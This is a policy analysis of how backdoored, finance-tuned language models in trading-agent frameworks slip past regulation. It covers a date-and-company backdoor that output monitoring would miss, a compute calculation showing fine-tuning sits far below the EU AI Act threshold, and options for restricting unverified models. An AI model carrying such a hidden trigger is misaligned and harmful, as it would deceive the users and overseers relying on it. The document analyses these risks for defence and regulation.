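- The SEC official in charge of investment management told advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands", as Jarvis (2026), in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, reports.

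The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, called for banks to list all models in use, have them independently validated and keep monitoring their output. Yao and colleagues object that such monitoring assumes manipulation leaves traces in the output. A backdoor tied to one company and one future date would leave none until that date.

A firm with a duty may also be unprepared to carry it out. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

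### The gap in the EU's rules

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Open-source developers have fewer duties, but they must still publish a summary of their training data. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who tunes a model for finance normally becomes a provider too only if the tuning used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

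A common estimate of training computation is:

operations = 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold, a third of this, is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the weights on 4,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/400,000 of the threshold. The publisher of a finance-tuned model could therefore plant a backdoor while staying far below the threshold for the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The developer of the base model has to describe its own training data, but that description doesn't cover examples someone else added later.

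The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems cover financial uses such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but they don't list trading or investment advice. The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to cause significant harm, including open-source ones. A lawyer could argue that this ban covers a backdoored investment agent, though it's uncertain whether it applies to someone who released only a model file. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users under the Act.

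A second law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied to banks, investment firms and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. They must assess technology suppliers before signing a contract and keep a register of the contracts, and they remain fully responsible. A paid endpoint fits these rules well. A free download has no contract to register, so the firm would have to handle it under DORA's general rules for the firm's own systems. DORA doesn't apply to private individuals.

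### What Congress and the Bank of England asked about

On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for customers, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations. They requested answers by 31 July, but a later news search found no published reply.

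Of the two questions on market-wide and security risks, one is about herding, where agents with similar training all make the same trades, and the other is about agents acting on false information or planted instructions. The letter comes closest to discussing poisoned models when it mentions agents "programmed to prefer particular financial products", but it raises this as another possible cause of herding. None of the 13 questions is about who should check a downloaded model for a backdoor.

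Foster and Sherman also urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software, which the agency had withdrawn in 2025. That proposal was closer to the problem of a slanted model because it dealt with biases built into a model's design. But it applied only to brokers and advisers, so it would not have covered a stranger who uploads a model file.

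The Bank of England has concentrated on herding too. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on it. In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), warned that agents responding alike to the same "prompts or triggers" could make prices swing more in a crisis. She meant market events, not the hidden triggers of a backdoor. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

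Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch in case faulty models cause a crash. Like the simulated halt, such a switch could also stop a backdoor that made thousands of agents sell at once, but it wouldn't stop a model that loses its users 2% a month. She said that regulators hadn't designed today's rules for autonomous agents and that having humans approve every action is unlikely to be realistic. Her most immediate concern, though, was AI's growing ability to carry out cyberattacks.

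### Should frameworks restrict custom models?

TradingAgents accepts any model name a user types in, and few users will run 1,230 paired tests first. Maintainers could protect the other users with a single decision to accept only a short list of models. The best argument for this restriction is that users wouldn't have to do work that even researchers find difficult.

A short list also has drawbacks for careful users. Someone who wants a local model for privacy would have to send their prompts to a company again and pay for each call. The list would also concentrate users on a few models, which makes the herding that worries Foster, Sherman and Breeden more likely. A few hundred similar agents were enough to crash Wang and Saxena's simulated market. A break-in at a popular provider could also affect all its customers. Yao and colleagues compare this danger to the SolarWinds attack, in which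 one compromised update mechanism affected 18,000 organisations.

Restrictions can also serve the interests of whoever imposes them. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they don't let outside AI agents act inside customers' accounts, while Wells Fargo allowed agents at the customer's own risk. These policies concern agents that log in with a customer's password, not custom models. Schwab's chief executive asked "who's liable?" if something goes wrong, according to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*. But National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) names a motive besides security, which is that agents could move customers' cash to accounts that pay more interest. By one estimate, that would cost banks $47 billion a year. A framework that earned money from the models on its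 list would have a similar conflict of interest.

A list is also easy to get around in open-source software, since anyone can delete the check and share the altered copy. Even in an unaltered copy, a list of names wouldn't block a bad model, because whoever runs the server decides which weights to serve under each name. A list of file hashes would work for local models, but maintainers would have to update it for every new compressed version. Maintainers would also seem to be vouching for models that no available test can show to be safe.

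There are several options between a closed list and no restriction:

- The framework could show a warning with the file's hash, its source and whether anyone has verified the publisher. This costs little, but many users will click past it.
- It could accept only listed models by default and let users turn the restriction off. People who need a local model keep that choice, and beginners have to make a deliberate decision.
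- It could give unverified models fewer permissions. They might write ratings and trade pretend money, for example, but need a person's approval for each real order.

Brokers already offer versions of the third option. Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade by default. Finder reports that about 200,000 customers have opened accounts for agents there. Coinbase lets customers cap the agent's capital and trade size, according to Boston 25 News. Schwab plans to let agents view an account without being able to move money.

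Restricting an unverified model's permissions is the most convincing compromise, because it limits the damage even if nobody can tell whether the model is bad. The effect depends on the framework. TradingAgents can't place orders, so a clear warning may be enough. In NOFX's Autopilot mode, requiring approval for each order from an unverified model would remove the main danger but also much of the mode's convenience.

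A broker can enforce such limits more reliably than a framework, since users can't edit the broker's software. But the broker doesn't know which model is behind an order, so it would have to apply the same limits to every agent.
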